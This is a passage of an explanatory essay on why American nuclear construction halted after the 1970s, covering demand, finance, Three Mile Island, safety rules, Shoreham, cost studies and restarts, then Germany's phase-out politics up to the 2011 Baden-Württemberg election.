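### What had gone wrong before 1979

Utilities had ordered reactors expecting demand for electricity to grow much faster than it did. Electricity use grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), part of a study for Congress. Over ten years, the first rate would double demand, while the second would raise it by less than a third. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had raised the price of electricity and slowed the economy, but most utilities ignored both effects and forecast demand by extending past trends.

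As a result, utilities built too much capacity. A utility usually wants 15 to 20 percent more than its customers need at the busiest hour. Even though utilities had cancelled dozens of plants, the national margin rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982, with a peak of about 37 percent in between, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

Utilities were also running short of money. Private utilities raised 30 percent of their capital from outside investors in 1965, and by 1980 they needed 53 percent. Borrowing was becoming harder as their bond ratings fell. In a sample of 73 companies, 89 percent had good ratings in 1965 and 50 percent did in 1975. By then the average utility's shares were selling for less than the value of the assets behind them, so issuing new shares to pay for a reactor would have left existing shareholders worse off.

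This hurt reactors most because they were expensive and slow to build. Regulators often let a utility charge customers for a plant only once it produced electricity, so the utility had to carry the financing costs that built up during construction. Between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold after inflation, compared with about threefold for a coal plant. Coal plants also took 40 to 50 percent less time to build.

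The industry had brought some of this on itself. In the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric sold reactors at guaranteed prices, lost money and stopped. AIER argues that by then the sales had led utilities to follow one another in ordering reactors. If so, some orders of the early 1970s were never sound, and the 1973 peak is a poor baseline for measuring what the country later gave up. Koomey and Hultman add that some builders started work with as little as a tenth of the design finished. Ebinger (2011), in *Three Strikes and Out?*, blames utilities and manufacturers for wanting their own designs, which left regulators with little to carry over from one licensing case to the next.

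Local opposition and concern about nuclear dangers were also restraining construction in some places before the accident in 1979. Residents fought Bell Station, a plant planned for Cayuga Lake in New York, because they expected its warm water to pollute the lake, and the utility dropped it in 1972. In 1976, California passed a law that barred new sites until the federal government had settled what to do with nuclear waste, among other conditions. The law contributed to the cancellation of four reactors.

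The EIA's 1983 study collected the reasons for the first 100 cancellations from utilities and state regulators' rulings. Lower demand forecasts were cited for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, changing or uncertain regulation for 38 and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage for 18. Many cancellations had more than one reason. State authorities forced six cancellations by refusing a certificate, sometimes because they saw no need for the plant.

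The reasons utilities gave for cancelling reactors call for some caution, because utilities were often trying to recover the lost money from their customers. Regulators allowed this only for spending they considered prudent, so a company had reason to blame events outside its control. Accounts of the same decision also differ. Georgia Power cancelled the original Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in 1974. The EIA lists falling demand forecasts and finance among the reasons, while POWER Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* cites citizen opposition and regulatory changes.

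### What the accident added

After the accident the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. It granted four full-power licences in 1978, none in 1979 and two in 1980. It also began to require an approved evacuation plan before a plant could get its licence. Such delays were expensive for a utility with a nearly finished plant. New bonds from a well-rated utility paid about 13.4 percent in 1980, and a company that had borrowed a billion dollars at that rate would have paid some $110 million in interest over ten months.

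The accident also showed utilities and their lenders that a company could lose an expensive plant in a morning without injuring anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an accident that disabled a reactor would cost several billion dollars, of which insurance covered only a fraction. Lenders had reason to worry about that even if they had no fear of radiation. General Electric said in its 1979 annual report that the accident had made the future of nuclear energy more difficult, and over the next five years its customers cancelled 14 of its reactors during construction.

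Still, much of the damage to utilities' credit came before Three Mile Island. The share of companies with good bond ratings fell by 28 percentage points between 1970 and 1975 and by another 13 points, to 37 percent, between 1975 and 1980. Only the last part of the second drop could have resulted from the accident.

The fate of the unfinished reactors is a better measure of the accident's effect. At the end of 1978, utilities had 125 reactors on order that were not yet operable. Of these, 51 had received full-power licences by 1996, utilities cancelled 71, and work on the other three stopped indefinitely. Poberejsky and Gex count 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, of which utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. By either count, about 50 reactors opened despite the accident.

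Cancellations did speed up after the accident. From 1974 to 1978 utilities cancelled 46 of the 203 reactors on order at some point in those years, or 23 percent. In the next five years they cancelled 54 of 125, or 43 percent. They also cancelled more plants already under construction. Poberejsky and Gex count 32 such cancellations between 1980 and 1984, and only three before the accident.

This is the best evidence that the accident did real harm to the industry, but other factors were also hurting it. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, and forecasts of demand were still falling. Utilities had also cancelled their least advanced projects first. By 1980 they had none left that existed only on paper, so any later cancellations had to involve more advanced projects.

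Companies also did not bear the full cost of abandoning half-built reactors. Utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982, but regulators usually let them recover much of the loss from customers over about ten years, and they could deduct the loss from their taxable income. The EIA calculated that investors bore only about a third of the cost under this arrangement, and it warned that the tax deduction encouraged companies to cancel plants at a later stage than they otherwise would have.

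### How much of the halt fear explains

Poberejsky and Gex argue that the accident was the main cause. They combined the building records of other countries into an artificial comparison country and treated the gap between it and the United States as the effect of Three Mile Island. They conclude that without the accident the United States could have 200 more reactors today.

That estimate is much too high. The method assumes that nothing else set the United States apart at about the same time, but the collapse in its reactor orders after 1974 did. Construction lags orders, so the collapse affected construction some years later, around the time of the accident, and the method would attribute that effect to Three Mile Island. The estimate also requires far more reactors than utilities had on order. If they had finished every reactor that they cancelled or halted after 1978, they would have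 had 74 more. The other 126 would have needed new orders, at about three a year for four decades. Utilities ordered reactors at about that rate from 1975 to 1978, but cancelled all of them.

Koomey and Hultman attribute the end of reactor orders mainly to economics. They accept that the accident raised costs and caused delays at plants already under construction, but they doubt that utilities would have ordered more reactors without it. The Tennessee Valley Authority's record gives this view some support. The federal utility had no trouble borrowing, yet it cancelled four reactors in 1982, citing lower demand forecasts.

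Weak demand and high interest rates alone do not explain why utilities turned away from reactors, because coal plants faced both. Between 1972 and 1982 utilities cancelled 100 reactors but only 39 plants that burned coal, oil or gas. In the early 1980s they still planned to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, but only 11 gigawatts of nuclear ones. Much of the difference was probably due to reactors' faster-rising costs and longer construction times, which were evident before 1979, but the risk of another accident may also have contributed.

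Others blame regulation. AIER says that activist regulators contributed to delays and cost overruns, and Ebinger describes how opponents used courts and hearings to hold up plants until they no longer made financial sense. The history *Three Mile Island* calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. If the rules that followed had caused the later cancellations, utilities should have cited regulation more often after 1979. But the EIA found that how often utilities cited most reasons changed little between 1972 and 1982. The exception was the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage, which they cited more in the later years. Stricter safety rules were one cause of higher costs, so regulation may have contributed more to the cancellations than the utilities' answers suggest.

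The evidence limits how much of the decline public fear can explain, though it does not support a single percentage. The accident can account for at most about the last tenth of the fall in new orders. Its effect on unfinished reactors was probably larger. Utilities cancelled 54 reactors between 1979 and 1983, compared with about 28 if they had continued at the rate of the previous five years. The accident, record interest rates and weak demand all contributed to the other 26, and part of the accident's effect came from financial risk and justified safety rules rather than public fear. A full estimate would also include fear from before 1979, but state refusals, where that fear is easiest to see, stopped only six of the first 100 cancelled reactors.

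It is harder to know why utilities went so long without ordering reactors. They had plenty of spare capacity until at least 1984, which is enough to explain those years. After that, fear may have discouraged them, but the market had also changed. A 1978 law let independent companies compete to supply power. Koomey and Hultman quote Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, who argues that this competition ended nuclear construction because investors, rather than customers, would now have to pay if a plant ran over budget. If Bradford is right, utilities might have avoided reactors even if the public had forgotten Three Mile Island.

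### Restarts and new plans

Georgia Power revived the Vogtle project decades after cancelling the original reactors. The NRC licensed two new ones in 2012, both Westinghouse AP1000s, and they opened in 2023 and 2024. They did not lead to many more orders. During construction and startup the NRC had to approve nearly 200 changes to their licences, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). The renewed certification includes many of those changes, so the next buyer should not have to seek approval for them.

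Owners are also trying to reopen three closed plants: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island. The federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion for the work. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that all three closed before their licences expired, mostly because their electricity was too expensive. Replacing Duane Arnold's output with cheaper sources such as wind was supposed to save customers $300 million. Data centres now need more power, and technology companies have agreed to pay a premium for electricity from two of the plants.

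Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, finished loading fuel in November 2026, after a pause in September when one fuel assembly tilted out of position. The reactor is still shut down while Holtec tests its safety systems, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). No commercial reactor anywhere is known to have produced electricity again after its owner began to decommission it.

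Three Mile Island Unit 1 was down for refuelling when the neighbouring reactor melted down in 1979. It restarted in October 1985 and ran until September 2019. Its owner had announced the closure in 2017, and *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* (Pell, Hearty and Allard, 2022) discusses that decision in light of regional energy markets, state rules and local activism. The plant is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. In September 2026 the NRC found that a restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Some residents are still worried, but regulators expect the plant to produce power by the middle of 2027 (The Express, *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027*, 2026).

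If fear had kept reactors closed, Three Mile Island should have been one of the last places to reopen one. But public support for nuclear power has also recovered, so the restart doesn't show that money alone decides whether reactors reopen. The risks also remain. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that the owners are not spending enough on safety, and that plants of this age were not designed for today's more extreme weather.

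Plans for new reactors are less advanced. In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally committed to lend $17.5 billion for parts that take years to make, enough for up to ten AP1000s (World Nuclear News, *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain*, 2026). In October the Department of Commerce outlined a $120 billion agreement with South Korea to build eight large reactors in the United States, but *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) lists no settled sites for them. *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposal for up to six more reactors.

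None of these is an order like those utilities placed in 1973, which committed them to pay at least a cancellation fee. An agreement in Indiana among the utility AEP, Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy comes closer to solving the problem Bradford described. If the companies build the 960-megawatt plant, Amazon will buy its electricity under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and running it, according to *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy* (Walton, 2026).

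## How safety rules and delay raised the cost of building

After Three Mile Island, new safety rules forced utilities to redesign and rebuild parts of their unfinished reactors. Hearings, lawsuits and local resistance kept some finished plants closed while interest on the debt built up. The resulting costs discouraged new orders, even though there was no national ban. But costs had been climbing steeply since the late 1960s, and bad management explains much of the rise, so the accident was only partly to blame.

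### New rules for half-built plants

In the 1970s an American utility needed a construction permit to start building a reactor and an operating licence to run it. Years passed between the two, and the rules could change in the meantime. A backfit is a design change that a regulator requires in a plant already built or under construction. It costs much more than including the same feature in a new design, because the owner pays for the original work, for tearing it out and for redoing it.

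After the accident the NRC issued a long list of such requirements, many aimed at what had gone wrong in the control room. Plants had to install instruments to show whether the core was losing cooling water and whether a relief valve was really open. They also had to improve their control rooms and put an adviser trained in accident analysis on every shift. According to News 12's *Power of the People*, the NRC also widened the emergency planning zone to 10 miles around each plant.

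These requirements came on top of a decade of others. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, uses licensing records to date the turning point to about 1970. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to write its own environmental review of every reactor. Licensing stopped for 18 months. Applications for construction permits took an average of 14 months before the ruling, 40 months if they were already under review when it came, and 33 months if they were filed later. Reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause.

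Touran (2020) reports that the number of engineering standards for nuclear equipment rose from 400 in 1970 to 1,800 in 1978. He estimates that retrofits added 28 percent to capital costs on average. He attributes only 12 percent of the retrofit spending to Three Mile Island, half to other regulation, and the rest to the utilities' own improvements.

Opponents could challenge a plant in public hearings, and critics of the system often say they used the hearings to stall construction. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, tested this on plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. By Benson's summary, hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections in Cohen's sample and upheld only four major ones. Yet cases in which opponents raised accident safety took about 11 months longer than others from the same year, while procedural objections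 had no measurable effect on how long a case took. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own uncertainty about whether the reactors were safe. The sample ends before Three Mile Island, which increased that uncertainty.

### What a delay costs

The overnight cost of a plant is what it would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest on the money spent. Interest during construction is the financing cost that builds up before the plant earns anything. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over T years and pays interest at a yearly rate r, then

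final cost = overnight cost × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (rT)

The utility spends the overnight cost in T equal yearly instalments, and the formula adds compound interest to each instalment from the end of that year until the plant opens. The figures below are illustrative and use an interest rate of 10 percent.

| Overnight cost | Years to build | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 7 | $5.4 billion |
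| $4 billion | 12 | $7.1 billion |
| $6 billion, after backfits | 12 | $10.7 billion |

Five extra years add $1.7 billion to the cost of an identical plant. Backfits that raise the overnight cost by half add another $3.6 billion, of which $1.6 billion is interest. Together, the delay and the backfits almost double the total cost.

A delay at the end raises the cost even more, because by then the owner has borrowed all the money. If the utility builds the $4 billion plant in seven years and then waits five more years for permission to run it, the final cost is about $8.7 billion. Opponents therefore did the most financial harm when they delayed a reactor that was already built.

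In practice, inflation reduced the cost of delay. The Energy Information Administration's 1986 report *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covers 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, including financing, the cost per kilowatt rose from about $700 for the earliest reactors to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Only a quarter of that increase came from interest and other time-related costs, partly because inflation exceeded the interest rate in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. The rest came from the land, labour, materials and equipment that went into each plant.

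When construction took 1 percent longer, the overnight cost was 1.2 percent higher on average. The agency warned against reading this as cause and effect, since changing rules, idle crews and work that had to be redone could produce both. Still, the last row of the table is more realistic than the second, because a plant that took twelve years to build usually had a higher overnight cost as well.

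### Shoreham

In 1965, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) decided to build a 540-megawatt reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, New York. It expected to spend $124 million and open the plant in 1973. It eventually spent more than $5 billion, and the plant never sold any power.

Much of the trouble with the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) reactor came before 1979. *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y.* (Yesawich, 1987), an appeals court opinion, reviews the findings of the state's utility regulator. In 1968 LILCO's head of engineering advised postponing the project. The board instead enlarged the reactor to 820 megawatts but kept the building around it the same size, so workers got in one another's way. Two weeks after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, LILCO halted engineering work with the design 55 percent complete. When work resumed, the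 contractor assigned less experienced engineers, whose drawings fell behind construction. In a 1977 survey, workers spent 21 percent of their time on direct construction work, against an industry average of 31.5 percent. By the time of Three Mile Island, according to News 12, the estimated cost had passed $1 billion, more than eight times the original figure.

The accident created a new veto point, a stage at which one body can stop a project. A plant now needed an approved evacuation plan, and evacuations need police, buses and schools, which local governments control. Suffolk County had cooperated with LILCO for twelve years, but in February 1983 its legislature decided that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and that adopting one would mislead them. The argument had some basis, because Long Island's main roads lead west towards New York City, and people living east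 of the plant would have had to drive past it to leave.

LILCO wrote its own plan, with its employees directing traffic, but a state court held that a private company had no authority to do police work. In May 1985 the county executive, Peter Cohalan, changed sides and ordered the county to take part in planning, but a judge found he lacked the power to do so, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry*. Even the federal government, which wanted the plant to open, had to ask a court to let an emergency exercise go ahead, as Gomez explained on behalf of the Justice Department in *Declaration of Raphael O. Gomez*.

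Meanwhile the state regulator had reviewed whether LILCO had spent its money prudently. After hearing testimony that filled more than 11,600 pages, it barred the company in December 1985 from charging customers for $1.395 billion of the cost. Three commissioners dissented because they wanted to disallow at least $1.875 billion. Shareholders had to absorb the loss, and other utilities with half-built reactors could see that finishing a plant no longer guaranteed recovering its cost. Politics may have influenced such decisions. Benson cites research finding that state regulators later allowed lower profits for utilities whose plants had drawn protests.

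According to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority in 1986 and empowered it to buy LILCO's assets and close Shoreham. In early 1989 LILCO agreed to hand over the plant for one dollar in a settlement that allowed it to raise its rates, so customers paid for much of Shoreham. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the NRC granted a full operating licence six weeks later. By then LILCO put the cost at $5.6 billion, about 45 times the first estimate. Consumer prices had roughly quadrupled over the same period.

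Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who fought the plant, told the Long Island Press that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Hurricane Gloria had doomed it. The hurricane, in 1985, left parts of the island without power for up to two weeks while LILCO's chairman stayed on holiday in Italy. The outage and his absence gave residents a fair reason to doubt that the company could manage an emergency.

The accident in Pennsylvania explains little of Shoreham's cost overrun, but it was a major reason the plant never opened. Without the new planning rule, the county would have had no comparable means of stopping it.

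Seabrook, in New Hampshire, faced the same obstacle but eventually opened. Its planning zone included part of Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit evacuation plans. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could approve a utility's own plan, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. The first reactor received its full licence in 1990, and the second was never finished. New Hampshire's government wanted the plant, which was the important difference from Shoreham, a plant New York's government was prepared to buy in order to close.

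Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) reports that California's Diablo Canyon plant was effectively complete by 1973 but did not enter commercial operation until 1985, after major work to strengthen it against earthquakes. State agencies and activists pressed for scrutiny of the plant's earthquake safety, which revealed real faults. In 1981, days after the plant received a licence for low-power tests, its owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong drawings when analysing some of the earthquake supports.

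### How much of the rise came from safety rules

Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of safety rules on building costs from the effects of other changes. The rules multiplied in the same years that reactors grew larger, builders took on more projects than they could manage, and construction workers became less productive.

Construction costs had already risen by 190 percent among plants finished before the Three Mile Island accident, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants half-built in 1979 cost 2.8 times as much as earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The accident doesn't account for all of that gap, since these plants were also started later, when costs were already higher. A few plants avoided almost all of the added cost and delay. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under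 construction at the time of the accident, and its owner still finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, compared with nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants of that generation.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where two of them worked, calls the United States an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries and fell in South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors. The researchers concluded that rising costs are not inherent in the technology.

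Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticised both the use of overnight costs and the data. Overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of what an investor pays for a slow project. The Korean figures came from the country's own utility, and no independent auditor had checked them. The French figures, from the national audit office, left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Adding those costs and full interest raises the total for the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion. Korea was also the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that their critics had confused separate things, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs.

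The critics are right that the study can't show reactors were a good investment, but it is better evidence on whether America was unusual. The study leaves out almost a third of the French programme's cost, which is a serious fault. American costs rose several times over, though, so unless the missing French costs fell mostly on the later plants, something drove up costs in the United States that affected France much less.

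*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to explain the rise in costs. It divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The government database used in the study lists several intertwined causes for the rise in indirect costs, including new safety rules, designers' reactions to those rules, rework and low morale.

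They then examined the containment building, because they could reconstruct its cost from design drawings. Its dimensions were the same in 1987 as in 1976, but workers installed 40 percent less steel and half as much concrete per hour. Productivity dropped abruptly between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident. The researchers attribute about 30 percent of the increase in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work.

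That 30 percent is the best single number available, but it is rough, because the researchers had to judge what caused each change. It is probably a minimum for this building, since they counted redesigns as research and development even where safety was one of the aims. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, so the figure is a poor estimate for whole plants.

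Management also had a large effect on costs. In the Energy Information Administration's sample, utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35 percent less, before financing, than those that hired an outside manager, though both groups worked under the same federal rules. The agency still could not say how much of the overall rise came from regulation and how much from management. Utilities were also poor at predicting the increases. For plants begun in 1974 and 1975, they expected to spend $615 per kilowatt, before financing and in 1982 dollars, but spent $2,346.

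The number of veto points may explain some of the difference between countries. In *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Benson finds that reactors took an average of 7.4 years to build worldwide, but only 5.5 in East Asia. Countries that gave more power to regional and local governments took longer. One standard deviation more decentralisation was associated with about eight extra months for a typical large reactor. The pattern disappears when Benson compares only reactors of the same model, perhaps because few models were built in very different countries. India also weakens the explanation, because it is a federal country that steadily shortened its building times.

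Some of the delay also appears to have improved safety. Benson finds that a 1 percent longer wait for a reactor's operating licence was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reported minor safety incidents a month, after adjusting for the reactor's age and technical features. He does not claim to have proved cause and effect, but the finding is evidence against the view that the reviews were pure obstruction.

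### More careful operation

The accident also changed how utilities ran their existing reactors. President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report blamed people and organisations more than equipment. Operators had poor training and confusing instruments. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island later did, but nobody had passed on the lesson. The commission criticised the NRC for assuming that plants which met its rules were safe, and it called on the industry to set and enforce higher standards of its own.

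The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. AIER, which mostly blames government for the industry's troubles, describes this kind of joint work on best practice as a response to the accident. About every two years, the institute sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to inspect each plant and score it from 1, the best, to 5. The scores are not public, but the heads of the utilities learn how their plants compare with the others. A poor score can embarrass them in front of their peers and cost them money, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the scores into account. Above all, the companies had learned that one owner's accident could damage all of them, so each had a reason to care how its competitors ran their plants.

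American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. For a fleet of a hundred reactors, that gain equals the output of more than 50 additional reactors running at the 1980 rate, so the industry made up for many of the plants it had cancelled.

The institute was not solely responsible for the improvement, since the NRC had also tightened its supervision and reliability rose worldwide. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites evidence that part of the American gain came from the sale of plants to independent companies, which earned money only when their reactors ran. Peer review also did not catch every problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

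### Why the halt lasted without a ban

Once a reactor looked like a bad investment, utilities would not order one even if opponents stopped campaigning. Legal limits need continued political support, because parliaments can repeal a ban and a moratorium with an end date lapses unless somebody renews it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, nobody began building a new reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013, largely because gas plants looked cheaper and earlier reactor projects had suffered many delays.

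The gap then made the next reactor more expensive. Suppliers closed or turned to other work, and experienced engineers and welders retired. When Georgia Power built two new reactors at its Vogtle plant, their pressure vessels came from South Korea. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. They list gaps in skills and training among the likely reasons. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Vogtle took 15 years and cost $35 billion, compared with a first estimate of $14 billion, according to Route Fifty's *Nuclear power could solve US electricity needs. But at what cost?* (2024).

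The effects of regulation and lost experience are hard to separate here too. *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on the New Nuclear* (2022), an interview study, treats both as major causes of the cost of new plants. That cost has discouraged further orders. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *A Strategy for Financing the Nuclear Future*, no utility seems willing to order another large reactor after Vogtle, not even Georgia Power, which now has the most experience. The MIT Climate Portal (2026) counts more than 30 planned American reactors cancelled since 2000 and three built.

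Fear contributed to the original halt in reactor construction, but the halt continued for economic reasons after the fear had faded. Strictly speaking, a country that has lost the skills to build reactors cheaply is no longer exercising restraint, because it could not easily build them anyway.

The government has tried for decades to keep licensing from delaying reactors and raising their cost. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts, so a finished plant should not have to wait as Shoreham and Diablo Canyon did. Vogtle had this kind of licence. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews, starting in October 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also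 told it to reconsider the assumption that radiation risk is proportional to dose.

These changes should shorten reviews, but reviews are only one of the causes of delay. Pielke points out that the NRC can still order changes while a plant is under construction. Faster licensing will not increase the number of trained welders or make utilities more willing to risk another project like Vogtle. If the link Benson found between longer reviews and fewer incidents is causal, shorter reviews could also lead to more incidents.

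## How fear became law in Germany

Germany is the clearest case of public fear turning into law, because its utilities were still earning well from their reactors when parliament voted to close them. American utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly because they had become a bad investment. Germany had already passed a phase-out in 2002, and the government that reacted to Fukushima had itself weakened that law less than five months earlier. Foreign commentators often overlook this history when they describe the vote as panic after Fukushima.

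### From the vineyards to parliament

Most West Germans welcomed nuclear power at first. According to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, people expected reactors to supply as much as half of the country's electricity. The share reached about 30 percent in the 1990s.

The industry's first big defeat came at Wyhl, a village in the wine country near the French border. Farmers and winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun from their vines. In February 1975 police cleared a small group of protesters from the building site, and days later thousands more took it back. Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021) puts their number at 28,000. They stayed for months while the courts considered the case, and the utility never built the reactor. Campaigners elsewhere copied the tactic. After Three Mile Island, around 200,000 people demonstrated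 in Hanover and Bonn.

In 1980 activists from these campaigns helped to found the Green Party. A party has to contest every election, so it keeps campaigning between accidents, when protest movements tend to fade. German voting rules helped too. A party with at least 5 percent of the national vote gets seats in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in proportion to its votes. The Greens entered it in 1983 with 5.6 percent, which would probably have won them no seats under American or British rules. The environmental historian Joachim Radkau, quoted in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, thinks it obvious that Germany's unusually strong anti-nuclear movement and its unusually strong Green party are causally related. The foundation is close to the Greens, but the movement did come before the party, which supports Radkau's view.

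State governments license and inspect German reactors on behalf of the federal government, so a small party could gain some influence over the reactors by joining a state coalition. In 1985 Joschka Fischer became environment minister of Hesse, the first Green minister in any German state. The coalition broke up fourteen months later over a plutonium fuel factory.

### Chernobyl and the Social Democrats

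Around 1 May 1986, rain washed radioactive iodine and caesium from Chernobyl onto southern Germany. Parents kept children out of sandpits and farmers ploughed lettuce under. The federal government set a limit of 500 becquerels of iodine per litre of milk, while Hesse set its own at 20, which gave people little reason to trust either limit. Milk that met the federal limit could be twenty times over the limit in Hesse.

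The Chernobyl accident changed the position of the Social Democrats (SPD), one of the country's two large parties. They had promoted reactors under Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, who governed until 1982, but in August 1986 their party conference voted to give up nuclear power within ten years. The party had been divided on the question since the 1970s and was losing young voters to the Greens, so Chernobyl was probably not the only reason for the change.

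New reactor projects stopped in Germany before Chernobyl and in the United States before Three Mile Island, though people often blame the accidents for the halt. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that no German reactor project started construction after 1982. The last reactors from that period opened in 1988 and 1989. Chernobyl changed the outlook for existing reactors, because a party that could expect to govern again now wanted to close them.

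### The agreement of 2000 and the law of 2002

When the SPD returned to power in 1998, in coalition with the Greens, Germany had 19 reactors running. The coalition negotiated with the utilities for about two years rather than try to close the reactors by decree, because the utilities would have sued for the value of their property.

Under the agreement of June 2000, each reactor could run for the equivalent of 32 years from its start. The government converted the remaining years into an electricity allowance for each plant. The allowances totaled 2,623 terawatt-hours, or about sixteen years of output at the rate of the time. A utility could transfer part of an old plant's allowance to a newer one. In return for accepting the phase-out, the companies got a promise that the government would not interfere with safe plants until their allowances ran out. The 2002 law put the agreement into effect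 and banned new reactors.

The law set no closing dates, although the last plant would probably have used up its allowance in about 2022. A reactor that ran less could stay open longer, which gave utilities a reason to wait for a friendlier government, and only two plants closed in the law's first years, Stade in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) called the agreement "destruction of national property" and promised to revoke it.

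They partly did so in the autumn of 2010, while governing with the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). Their law let the seven oldest reactors run eight years longer and the other ten run 14 years longer, which moved the last closure to about 2036. Clean Energy Wire reports that about 40,000 people protested in Berlin.

### The spring of 2011

On 12 March 2011, the day of the first explosion at Fukushima, tens of thousands of people formed a human chain from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart, in a protest the anti-nuclear movement had planned long before the accident. Two days later Merkel suspended the lifetime extension for nuclear reactors for three months, and on 15 March the government ordered the seven oldest reactors offline for the same period.

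Stuttgart is the capital of Baden-Württemberg, which was due to vote on 27 March. The CDU had governed the state for 58 years, and the premier, Stefan Mappus, was one of the country's most outspoken supporters of nuclear power. *Green governments* (Potrafke and Wüthrich, 2020) collects the polls, which show in unusual detail how the accident affected the vote.

| | CDU | FDP | SPD | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
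| Election, March 2006 | 44.2% | 10.7% | 25.2% | 11.7% |
| Poll, February 2010 | 43% | 11% | 20% | 17% |
| Poll, 10–12 March 2011 | 42% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| Poll, 14–17 March 2011 | 39% | 5.5% | 22% | 24% |
| Election, 27 March 2011 | 39% | 5.3% | 23.1% | 24.2% |

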